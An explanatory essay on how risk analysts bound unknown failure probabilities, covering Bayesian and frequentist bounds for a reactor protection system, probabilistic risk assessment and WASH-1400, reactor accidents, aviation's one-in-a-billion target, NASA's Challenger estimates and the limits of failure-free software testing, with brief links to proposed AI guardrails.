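# How risk management bounds failure probabilities when the true process is unknown, and what carries over to advanced AI

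## What it means to bound an unknown failure probability

A reactor protection system is the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves its safe range. Suppose one such system has worked every time it was needed. The regulator still asks the assessor how likely the system is to fail next time. A clean record does not make that probability zero, and no instrument measures it directly, but the assessor can sometimes defend an upper bound, meaning a number that the true failure probability does not exceed.

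Engineers and banks bound unknown failure probabilities in four main ways. In accident analysis, they split an accident into a chain of events and combine the events' probabilities. In testing, they run the system many times and infer a bound from the absence of failures. Banks use loss data to estimate a loss that they should exceed only rarely. And where several descriptions of the world fit the evidence, an analyst can keep them all and use the worst answer that any of them gives. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this last approach as a guardrail against dangerous AI actions. The protection system is a simpler example for learning the concepts.

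### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The system's probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on a demand picked at random from real use. Equipment that works continuously, such as flight controls, has a failure rate per hour instead. Some flight-critical avionics must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, mention a railway signalling target a thousand times stricter. They doubt that anyone could ever justify high confidence in figures like these. Reactor protection targets are modest by comparison, at around 1 failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands.

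For Bishop and colleagues, the chance in software failure lies in which inputs trigger a failure and when the plant will produce them. They accept that a program that fails on certain inputs will fail on them every time, which some software experts used to cite as a reason not to use probability at all. The uncertainty about inputs is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. The assessor's ignorance of the pfd itself is epistemic uncertainty. Testing can reduce that ignorance, but a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still fail about once in a thousand demands.

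The data-generating process is whatever produces the demands and the failures (the plant, the maintenance crew, the code). Nobody knows its true form, so the assessor uses models of it. A model is plausible if the evidence has not ruled it out.

A best estimate of a failure probability differs from an upper bound on it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives both for one family of US reactors. The laboratory evaluated about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 and fed the relevant failures into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The best estimate was the mean pfd of 0.000022, which assumes no operator shuts the reactor down by hand. A cautious assessor might quote the 95th percentile, 0.000057, as the bound.

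The interval covers only the uncertainty within one model, though. Estimates from other studies ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0001, which includes the laboratory's result, but most of those studies identified the trip breakers (the switches that cut power to the control rods) as the main expected source of failure. The laboratory attributed less than 10% of the failure probability to the breakers and nearly half to a pair of circuit cards failing together. Models can therefore produce similar totals while differing on what causes the failures. For General Electric reactors, Idaho National Laboratory estimated 0.0000058, compared with typical earlier figures of 0.00001 to 0.00003. If the newer estimate is right, the earlier ones erred on the safe side, but best estimates are not designed to err in that direction.

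### Three models of one system

A small invented example shows how far apart the candidate numbers can lie. The assessor has three plausible models of the protection system:

- In the hardware model, only random component faults matter, and the pfd is 1 in 100,000.
- In the maintenance model, a crew occasionally disables redundant parts together, and the pfd is 1 in 10,000.
- In the software model, a defect makes the system fail on every demand of one unusual kind and on no others. That kind makes up 1% of demands, so the pfd is 1 in 100.

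The assessor gives each model a prior, its probability before the data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that model, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the resulting posterior weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Model | pfd | Posterior weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |
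| Maintenance | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| Software | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.000118 |

The most likely model gives a pfd of 0.00001, the weighted average is 0.000118 and the worst case is 0.01. About 85% of the average comes from the software model, which the assessor considers the least likely of the three. Moving one more percentage point of weight from hardware to software would nearly double the average, while halving the hardware pfd would hardly change it. Disagreements about the average are therefore mostly about how much weight to give the defect.

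An engineer who wants to know what to expect day to day can use the likeliest model. The average across models suits anyone weighing the cost of an improvement against the harm it would prevent. This average is also the probability of failure on the next demand, accounting for both chance and the assessor's ignorance, and Bishop and colleagues treat it as the number an expert might "plug in" to the safety case for the whole plant. A regulator who won't assume that any particular model is true looks at the worst case, as does a research manager deciding which uncertainty to resolve first.

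The choice can decide whether a system passes. At Sizewell B, a British reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s, the software-based primary protection system originally had to achieve a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. In the three-model example, the most likely figure meets that requirement, the average narrowly misses it, and the worst case is 100 times too high. If the requirement is relaxed to 1 in 1,000, the average passes easily but the worst case still fails.

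The average is also valid only for the purpose it was computed for. Suppose two identical units are installed side by side, so that the reactor loses protection only if both fail. If the software has a defect, both units have it and fail on the same demands. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 times 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the probability that both fail. Squaring the average of 0.000118 would give about 1 in 70 million, which is far too low because it treats the two failures as independent. Bishop and colleagues warn more broadly that a prior which is conservative for one measure of dependability will not generally be conservative for another.

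### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

A Bayesian credible bound is a number that the pfd is at or below with a stated posterior probability. In the example, the 99% credible bound is 0.0001, because the hardware and maintenance models together hold 0.99 of the weight. The average pfd is higher than this bound because the bound leaves out the last 1% of the probability, which accounts for most of the expected failures. Raising the stated probability to 99.5% raises the bound to 0.01.

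Suppose the system then passes 500 more simulated demands. The old posterior weights become the new priors. The probability of such a run was 0.995 under the hardware model, 0.951 under the maintenance model and only 0.0066 under the software model. The weight on the software model therefore drops from 0.01 to about 0.00007, and the average falls to about 0.0000185. The worst case over the three models stays at 0.01 until somebody adopts a rule for dropping models this implausible.

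A frequentist confidence bound uses no weights. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, define it as the largest pfd that the test results do not reject at a chosen significance level. For 500 demands without a failure, the 99% confidence bound is about 0.0092, since a system with a higher pfd would complete such a run less than 1% of the time. The 99% describes how reliably the procedure rejects systems with a higher pfd, not the probability that this system has a pfd below 0.0092.

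After the same 500 tests, the Bayesian bound is still 0.0001, roughly ninety times lower than the frequentist one. The whole difference comes from the assessor's prior beliefs. Ignoring those beliefs wastes information if they rest on good engineering evidence, but an assessor who cannot defend them is not justified in claiming the lower bound.

### A number, a confidence and a set of assumptions

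Both calculations treated the tests as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each demand comes from the same distribution and no demand affects another. Independence is fairly easy to satisfy in a protection system, because operators normally reset the system after each shutdown and the software starts again from the same state.

The distribution is harder to get right. It has to match the operational profile, the mix of demands that the system meets in real use. This matters because, according to research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defects cause failures only when the use of the software triggers them, and different accident sequences feed a protection system different temperatures, pressures and water levels. If the 500 tests had left out the unusual kind of demand on which the software model predicts failure, they would have provided no evidence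 against that model. The average would have stayed close to 0.00012, and an assessor could have reported a confidence bound of 0.0092 for a system whose true pfd was 0.01.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much a wrong profile can raise the bound. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the test mix matches real use, the 95% confidence bound is about 0.001. If the rarest class makes up about 10% of real demands rather than 0.2%, the same test results give a bound of 0.040, forty times higher. Another 300 tests of that class would have kept the increase to a little over twofold. Extra testing can therefore limit the effect of a doubtful profile, provided that the testers know which class may be more common in real use than they assumed.

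Testing also needs an oracle, the procedure that decides whether the system passed each test. A plant's oracle is relatively good because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. Where correct behaviour is harder to recognise, a record of no failures may only mean that the oracle did not detect the failures that occurred.

An upper bound therefore consists of a number, a confidence and the assumptions under which they hold. For the same evidence, a smaller number comes with lower confidence. The run of 500 tests supports a bound of 0.0092 at 99% confidence, or about 0.006 at 95%, so quoting the smaller figure without its confidence would make the system look better without any new evidence. The stated 99% applies only if the assessor is certain that the profile and the oracle are right. Doubt about either lowers the confidence by an amount that usually takes expert judgement to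 estimate, according to Bishop and colleagues.

The licensing of Sizewell B shows what happens when people leave parts of the claim unstated. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original claim of a 1 in 10,000 failure probability with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler, hardware-based backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Direct testing came only after licensing, when 5,000 simulated demands supported the claim of 1 in 1,000.

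The outcome looks sensible, but Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the assessor was in the 1 in 1,000 figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value. Whether that step is legitimate depends on how much doubt remains about the stronger claim and how bad the system might be if the claim is false. In the three-model example, the assessor is 99% confident in 1 in 10,000 and gives the remaining 1% to a failure probability of 1 in 100.

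### When the truth is not among the models

A worst-case bound needs no weights or confidence level when the candidate theories are equally credible. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote, the correct one may be in the minority, and the committee may approve a harmful action. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher, because the correct member's prediction was among those compared. Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues use posterior weights to decide which ones to include.

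The argument works only if the true model is in the set. In Bayesian terms, that model must start with a prior above zero, since Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of zero. The worst case of 0.01 for the protection system is an upper bound if the hardware, maintenance or software model is true. Suppose that none of them is, and that the pressure sensors degrade after fifteen years in service until the pfd reaches 0.1. An assessor who never included that model will still report 0.01 as the worst case and will find no sign of the problem in the calculation.

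Statisticians call this misspecification, and more data may not fix it. Bengio and colleagues note that with i.i.d. observations, the posterior concentrates on whichever available models have the smallest relative entropy to the truth, a measure of how closely their predicted distribution of observations matches the real one. A model can match ordinary observations very well and still be badly wrong about a rare failure. The problem is worse for the ageing sensors because the process itself changes over time. If the system behaves like the hardware model for its first fifteen years, each successful demand in those years makes the assessor more confident in that model, and nothing in the record gives the assessor a reason to add a fourth model.

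## Accident trees and numerical safety targets, from 1975

An engineer who can't list every way a structure might fail can still build it stronger than it needs to be. If the heaviest load a designer expects on a beam is 10 tonnes, a safety factor of 1.5 means building the beam to hold 15. The spare 5 tonnes cover weak steel, arithmetic mistakes and loads nobody thought of, and the designer doesn't have to estimate how likely any of these is. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance to aircraft makers, still lists such margins as one way to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

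A safety factor bounds a load but not the probability of exceeding it. Suppose the yearly peak load on the beam averages 8 tonnes and follows a bell curve. The peak exceeds 15 tonnes about once in 30,000 years if the standard deviation is 1.75 tonnes, and about once in 44 years if it is 3.5 tonnes. The safety factor is 1.5 in both cases, so an engineer needs data on the loads to know which case applies.

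Reactor designers treated accidents in much the same way. They picked a few severe events, called design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. For each one, they assumed that a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time, used pessimistic values for temperatures and flows, and showed that the core would stay cool. If the analysis is right, the plant survives that accident and milder ones of the same kind, but the analysis doesn't show how often something worse will happen.

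In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the US Congress that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if a pipe broke and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the probability of such an accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The experts put it at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), and the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

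### From a broken pipe to a core-melt frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) replaces that kind of poll with a calculation. The analyst splits the accident into smaller events, some of which have happened often enough to leave data, and combines their probabilities using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next in the plant, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

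In a hypothetical reactor, a small cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. After a break, the protection system must shut the reactor down, emergency pumps must inject water from a tank, and, when the tank runs low, the crew must switch the pumps to the water that has collected on the containment floor. If any of these three steps fails, the core melts.

The injection step needs a fault tree. Injection fails if a shared supply valve is closed or if both pumps fail. Each pump fails on 1 demand in 100, so if the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 times 0.01, or 0.0001. The valve is closed by mistake 1 time in 1,000. When probabilities are small, the chance that at least one of two events happens is close to their sum, so the chance that injection fails is about 0.0011.

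| What happens after the break | Probability, given the break | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown fails | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Shutdown works, injection fails | 0.0011 | 0.0000011 |
| Both work, crew fails to switch the pumps over | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| Total | 0.0042 | 0.0000042 |

The total is about 1 core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, and most of that risk comes from the crew. The pump figure depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the same bad repair, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-mode or common-cause failure.

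Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the analyst puts a band around each of them. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, a bell curve for the logarithm of the number, in which the 95th percentile is some multiple of the middle value. Suppose that multiple is 10 for the frequency of pipe breaks and 5 for the crew's error rate. The middle value for the crew path is 3 in a million. Multiplying the two upper values together would give a figure 50 times higher, but both estimates would have to be far too low at once. If their errors are independent, the multiple k for the product follows from

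ln k = √((ln 10)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 2.81, so k ≈ 17.

The 95th percentile for this path is therefore about 50 in a million. The average is about 13 in a million, roughly four times the median, because rare high values pull it up. For the whole tree, a computer draws a random value for every input and calculates the total, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the total that only 5% of the runs exceed.

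That percentile is an upper bound with 95% confidence if the bands are well calibrated, the errors are independent and the tree includes every important path. If the two estimates came from the same optimistic source, the right multiple would be 50, and the bound would triple.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, applied this method to two real plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year study with about 60 people and $4 million. His team estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. The team also gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, six times the central estimate, and wrote that the true value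 would almost certainly not exceed it.

The central figure for a core melt was higher than the 1 in a million that people had often quoted, and the accident trees showed why. Breaks of the largest pipes, which had received so much design effort, contributed only about a tenth as much as the dominant accidents. Small leaks contributed more, as did transients, which are ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that force the reactor to shut down. Testing, maintenance and human error were important factors in roughly half the safety systems.

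To support the bound, Rasmussen's team also pointed to nearly 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident affecting the public. They took this to suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. As a frequentist bound, that has a confidence of about 86%, because reactors with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 2,000 reactor-years without an accident about 14% of the time. The team argued for a still lower rate on the grounds that small accidents are usually much more common than large ones, and reactors of this type had not yet had even small ones. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on reactors following a pattern taken from fires, explosions and dam failures.

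Early reviewers did not agree on whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. NRC regulatory staff who read the August 1974 draft thought they were generally too conservative, though they also thought the draft should have covered more accidents. In 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

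They blamed sparse data, poor statistics, inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step to the next, and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Other mistakes overstated the risk. For example, the trees left out operators' ability to improvise, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

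The utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), disputed part of this. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the core-melt figure was at worst too low by less than a factor of 4, and was most likely quite pessimistic. The Lewis group also claimed that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), an EPRI report concluded that the study had perhaps understated them, but not necessarily by a great deal.

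The doubt about the error bands matters most to anyone relying on the upper bound. A best estimate can still be right if its error bands are too narrow, but an upper bound can't be trusted because it is derived from those bands. After the Lewis review, nobody could say what confidence level went with the upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about six months after the Lewis review, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and coolant drained through it. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity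 escaped.

The United States had by then accumulated about 450 reactor-years of commercial operation. The chance of a melt in that time was about 2% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 13% at the study's upper bound. One accident isn't enough to determine which figure was right, but it is evidence against the lower one.

The accident also supported the trees in part. A transient had led to a small loss of coolant, which human error had made worse, and Rasmussen's team had named all three as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in their report that neither the commission's researchers nor its regulators had adjusted their priorities to reflect this. The containment stayed intact, which was consistent with the study's prediction that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

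Suppose the invented reactor can also fail through a sequence like this, which the analyst has never thought of. A relief valve sticks open once in 100 reactor-years, and in 1 of 100 such cases the crew misreads the situation and turns off the injection pumps. This path alone gives 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, about 24 times the total in the table and twice the 95th percentile calculated for the table's largest path. Narrower bands on the pipe break or better data on the pumps would not have revealed it.

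### Why aviation asks for one in a billion

Aviation's safety target is a much smaller number than any in the reactor studies, and it came from different reasoning. The Federal Aviation Administration traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a rate of 1 per 10 million flight hours for severe accidents from all system failures combined.

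Checking that hundreds of hazards added up to less than this proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning system states (such as the loss of all flight controls) that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. They divided the allowance equally:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

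The first two figures are rough estimates from the accident record, and the 100 is an assumption made for convenience. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each just meeting the target, would use up five times the allowance. None of the steps involves measuring a particular aircraft, so the result is a target for the designer to meet, not a bound supported by evidence.

Even a large fleet's lifetime record is too short to show that a design meets the target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. A failure condition that exactly met the target would have about a 7% chance of occurring in that time, which agrees with the regulators' verbal standard that nobody should expect it in the life of an aircraft type. But if the fleet retired without such a failure, its record would support a bound of only about 4 in 100 million per hour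 at 95% confidence, forty times weaker than the target. The manufacturer must also show compliance before the aircraft carries passengers, so it has to rely on fault trees and engineering judgement, with all their assumptions.

FAA guidance describes the probability values only as aids to analysis, not as accident-rate goals. A manufacturer that calculates a failure probability of one in a billion still doesn't comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is, and the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. The result in the two-pump example depended heavily on assuming this independence.

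The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record is evidence for the whole package of redundant parts, inspections, crew procedures and numerical targets, but it doesn't show whether a particular one-in-a-billion calculation was right.

### The record of melted cores

Reactors have now run long enough to test the 1975 figure, at least crudely. By March 2011 the world's commercial power reactors had accumulated roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had 0.7 core melts. Five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

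That is 1 melt in about 2,800 reactor-years if we count five reactors, or 1 in about 4,700 if we count three accidents. The second count is better for a statistical test because one tsunami knocked out the power supplies of all three Fukushima reactors, so their failures were not independent. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 3%. The study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 fits the record much better, since about four accidents would be expected at that rate.

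Defenders of the estimates object to the pooling. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that had a graphite core, was unstable at low power, and lacked a Western-style containment building. Fukushima stood on a coast with a history of large tsunamis. The United States had seen one core melt in roughly 3,500 reactor-years by 2011. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 1 in 6, which is too high to justify rejecting the estimate. Rasmussen's team had also warned against applying their figure to reactors not yet built, which they expected to be safer.

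The objection is fair, but the industry also combined records from different kinds of reactors when those records were free of accidents. The 1975 study counted military reactors towards its 2,000 reactor-years. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* compared the study's core-melt figure with experience from US commercial reactors, then from water-cooled reactors worldwide, and then from those plus the US Navy's. It concluded that the figure could not be an underestimate. An analyst who counts the Navy's accident-free years as evidence about commercial plants has a weak case for leaving out foreign commercial plants once some of them melt. Critics can also add accidents to the list. Fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, though none of these reactors was water-cooled like those in the study.

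The narrower pool has too little data to test the estimate, while the wider pool has enough and suggests that the central figure is several times too low. Neither pool confirms the estimate of 1 in 20,000. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the Lewis panel, had doubted in a dissenting footnote that the method could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. There have been no further core melts since 2011, and the world total has passed about 20,000 reactor-years, but three accidents over that total is still about 1 per 6,700 reactor-years.

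### NASA's numbers before and after Challenger

The space shuttle is a harsher test, because it flew and failed often enough to check the estimates. NASA had helped develop the methods behind the Reactor Safety Study, but its administrator wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 1975 that the agency did not use the numerical part of the analysis, because it had too little data applicable to its own projects.

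After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also reported a much simpler estimate of about 1 in 25, based on 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets.

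NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The managers' figure implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing at least one shuttle by then, and the engineers' figure implied a 22% chance. Decades later, NASA's risk analysts used what the agency had since learned about the vehicle to estimate that the risk on the early flights was around 1 in 10 per flight. That may be somewhat high, since it would give only about an 8% chance of the 24 safe flights before Challenger. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

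The engineers' estimate was therefore much closer than the managers', though the retrospective analysis suggests that even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights. The managers had no event tree that could have produced their figure of 1 in 100,000. It was closer to a target, or a statement of what the programme needed to be true, but people repeated it as a finding.

### What a tree leaves out, and what it is still good for

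A tree bounds only the scenarios drawn in it, a limitation analysts call the problem of completeness. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they could not prove they had included every accident, but thought their systematic search made it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Lewis and colleagues accepted that trees cannot be complete in a mathematical sense and asked only for reasonable assurance that the missing contributions are small. They did not think Rasmussen's study had provided it for fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people.

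Analysts sometimes leave a scenario out deliberately. The study considered floods and tidal waves but set them aside as minor because designers already had to protect plants against them. That may have been correct for the American plants it covered, but the wave at Fukushima was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. A PRA that relies on the design basis in this way repeats any mistakes in it, and the final percentile doesn't reflect them.

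The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, has found the same habit in ordinary plant assessments. It lists assumptions that it says operating experience contradicts. Assessors assume that plants comply with safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. They also assume that designs are sound, despite hundreds of reported design problems, and that ageing causes no damage, although ageing materials have killed four workers. The group has long campaigned on nuclear safety and chose examples that support its case. Still, each assumption removes a branch from the tree or sets its probability to zero, which lowers the total.

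The parts of a PRA that can be checked have often been more accurate than the totals. A. E. Green, who ran a reliability service in England, reported to the 1975 study that his group's predictions for about 50 system elements were all within a factor of 4 of the failure rates later observed, and generally within a factor of 2. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to correct a bad estimate, but whole reactors fail too rarely for that.

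PRA's defenders mainly reply that it is useful for finding weaknesses even where nobody should trust the total probability it produces. An engineer deciding whether to spend money on pumps or on crew training needs only the relative probabilities of the accident paths, and an error that inflates them all by the same factor doesn't change their order. Lewis and colleagues recommended using PRA this way. They wanted the commission to move its research and inspections towards the largest risks, and to avoid absolute probabilities where the data were inadequate. The accident at Three Mile Island soon afterwards made their recommendation look very good.

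But rankings can also be wrong. Idaho National Laboratory's Westinghouse study found that the trip breakers contributed much less to failure than the older ranking had indicated, which implied that an engineer following that ranking would have spent money on the wrong part. Rankings also omit any scenario missing from the tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is their main reason for doubting that it transfers easily to AI.

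Nuclear regulators have responded by using the trees and the margins together. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to the Reactor Safety Study, covering five plants, and Rasmussen was among the commission's peer reviewers. Probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in US regulation, but according to the commission's description of the method, the agency combines the probabilities with qualitative engineering judgement, under the name "risk-informed, performance-based regulation".

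Under the commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, for example, a utility that wants to change the licensed design or operation of its plant calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage. An increase below 1 in a million per reactor-year counts as very small. Even if the calculated risk is low, the utility must also show that the plant keeps enough safety margin and several independent layers of protection, and must monitor the effects of the change afterwards.

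*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds some version of this combination in all five. Deterministic rules cover events that regulators consider unacceptable, and probabilities describe the wider range of risks. A plant that must survive the loss of any one pump will survive it whether the pump's true failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. That protection does not depend on the analyst's estimate of the rate, but it does require someone to have identified the pump as something that could fail.

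## What testing without failures can prove, from 1986

An accident tree covers only the failures that someone has thought of. In testing, the tester runs the system on many demands and counts every failure, including those with causes nobody imagined. If no failures occur, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the pfd from the number of tests. Around 1990, when engineers had started to use software to control airliners and shut down reactors, several researchers asked how low that bound could realistically go.

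### The bound from a clean run

Suppose the system fails on each demand with the same unknown probability p, and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The assessor chooses an allowed error, say 5%, and finds the p at which a clean run would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A system with any higher pfd would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so this p is the upper bound at 95% confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the bound for short runs. After 10 tests the exact bound is 0.26 and the rule gives 0.30, but after 1,000 tests the two differ by 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

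A regulator who wants 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001 needs 4,603 tests without a failure (ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9). At 95% confidence, 2,995 are enough. Tightening the target adds far more tests than raising the confidence level, because the number of tests is roughly inversely proportional to the target pfd. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million tests for a pfd of 1 in a million at 99% confidence.

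A single failure in the 4,603 tests would raise the 99% bound to about 0.0014. The tester would then need roughly 6,600 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.001.

Systems that meet the target can easily fail the test. One with a pfd of 0.0001, ten times better than required, has only a 63% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. For a 95% chance, the pfd has to be about 0.000011, roughly ninety times better than required. A manufacturer whose system fails will want to repair it and test it again. But if the repairs achieve nothing, a system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A regulator should therefore ask how many times the system was tested before it passed.

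The calculation also assumes that the pfd stays constant, so the result may not hold if the software later changes. The tests must follow the operational profile, and the oracle must detect failures. If it detects only half of them, the true pfd could be twice the calculated bound, or 0.002 in this example. Ashmore adds that the test hardware has to behave like the hardware in service. His method checks the software against its written requirements, so it can't detect errors in those requirements.

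### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to test software against aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails.

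| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A 95% bound would require a failure-free test three times as long. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Reliability-growth models use the record of failures and repairs during testing to estimate how reliable a program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs, and the logarithms of these probabilities lay close to a straight line. A flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in 10 hours. To keep the probability of failure over that time to 10⁻⁹, the failure probability per input must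 be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the straight line continued that far, the tester would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at normal operating speed. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The model can therefore be exactly right and still be no help. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an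 error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault might be.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. The expected test time is RKt/P, where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the mission length in hours and P is the allowed failure probability. With R at a tenth of a second and the same target as before, the test times fall steeply.

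| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
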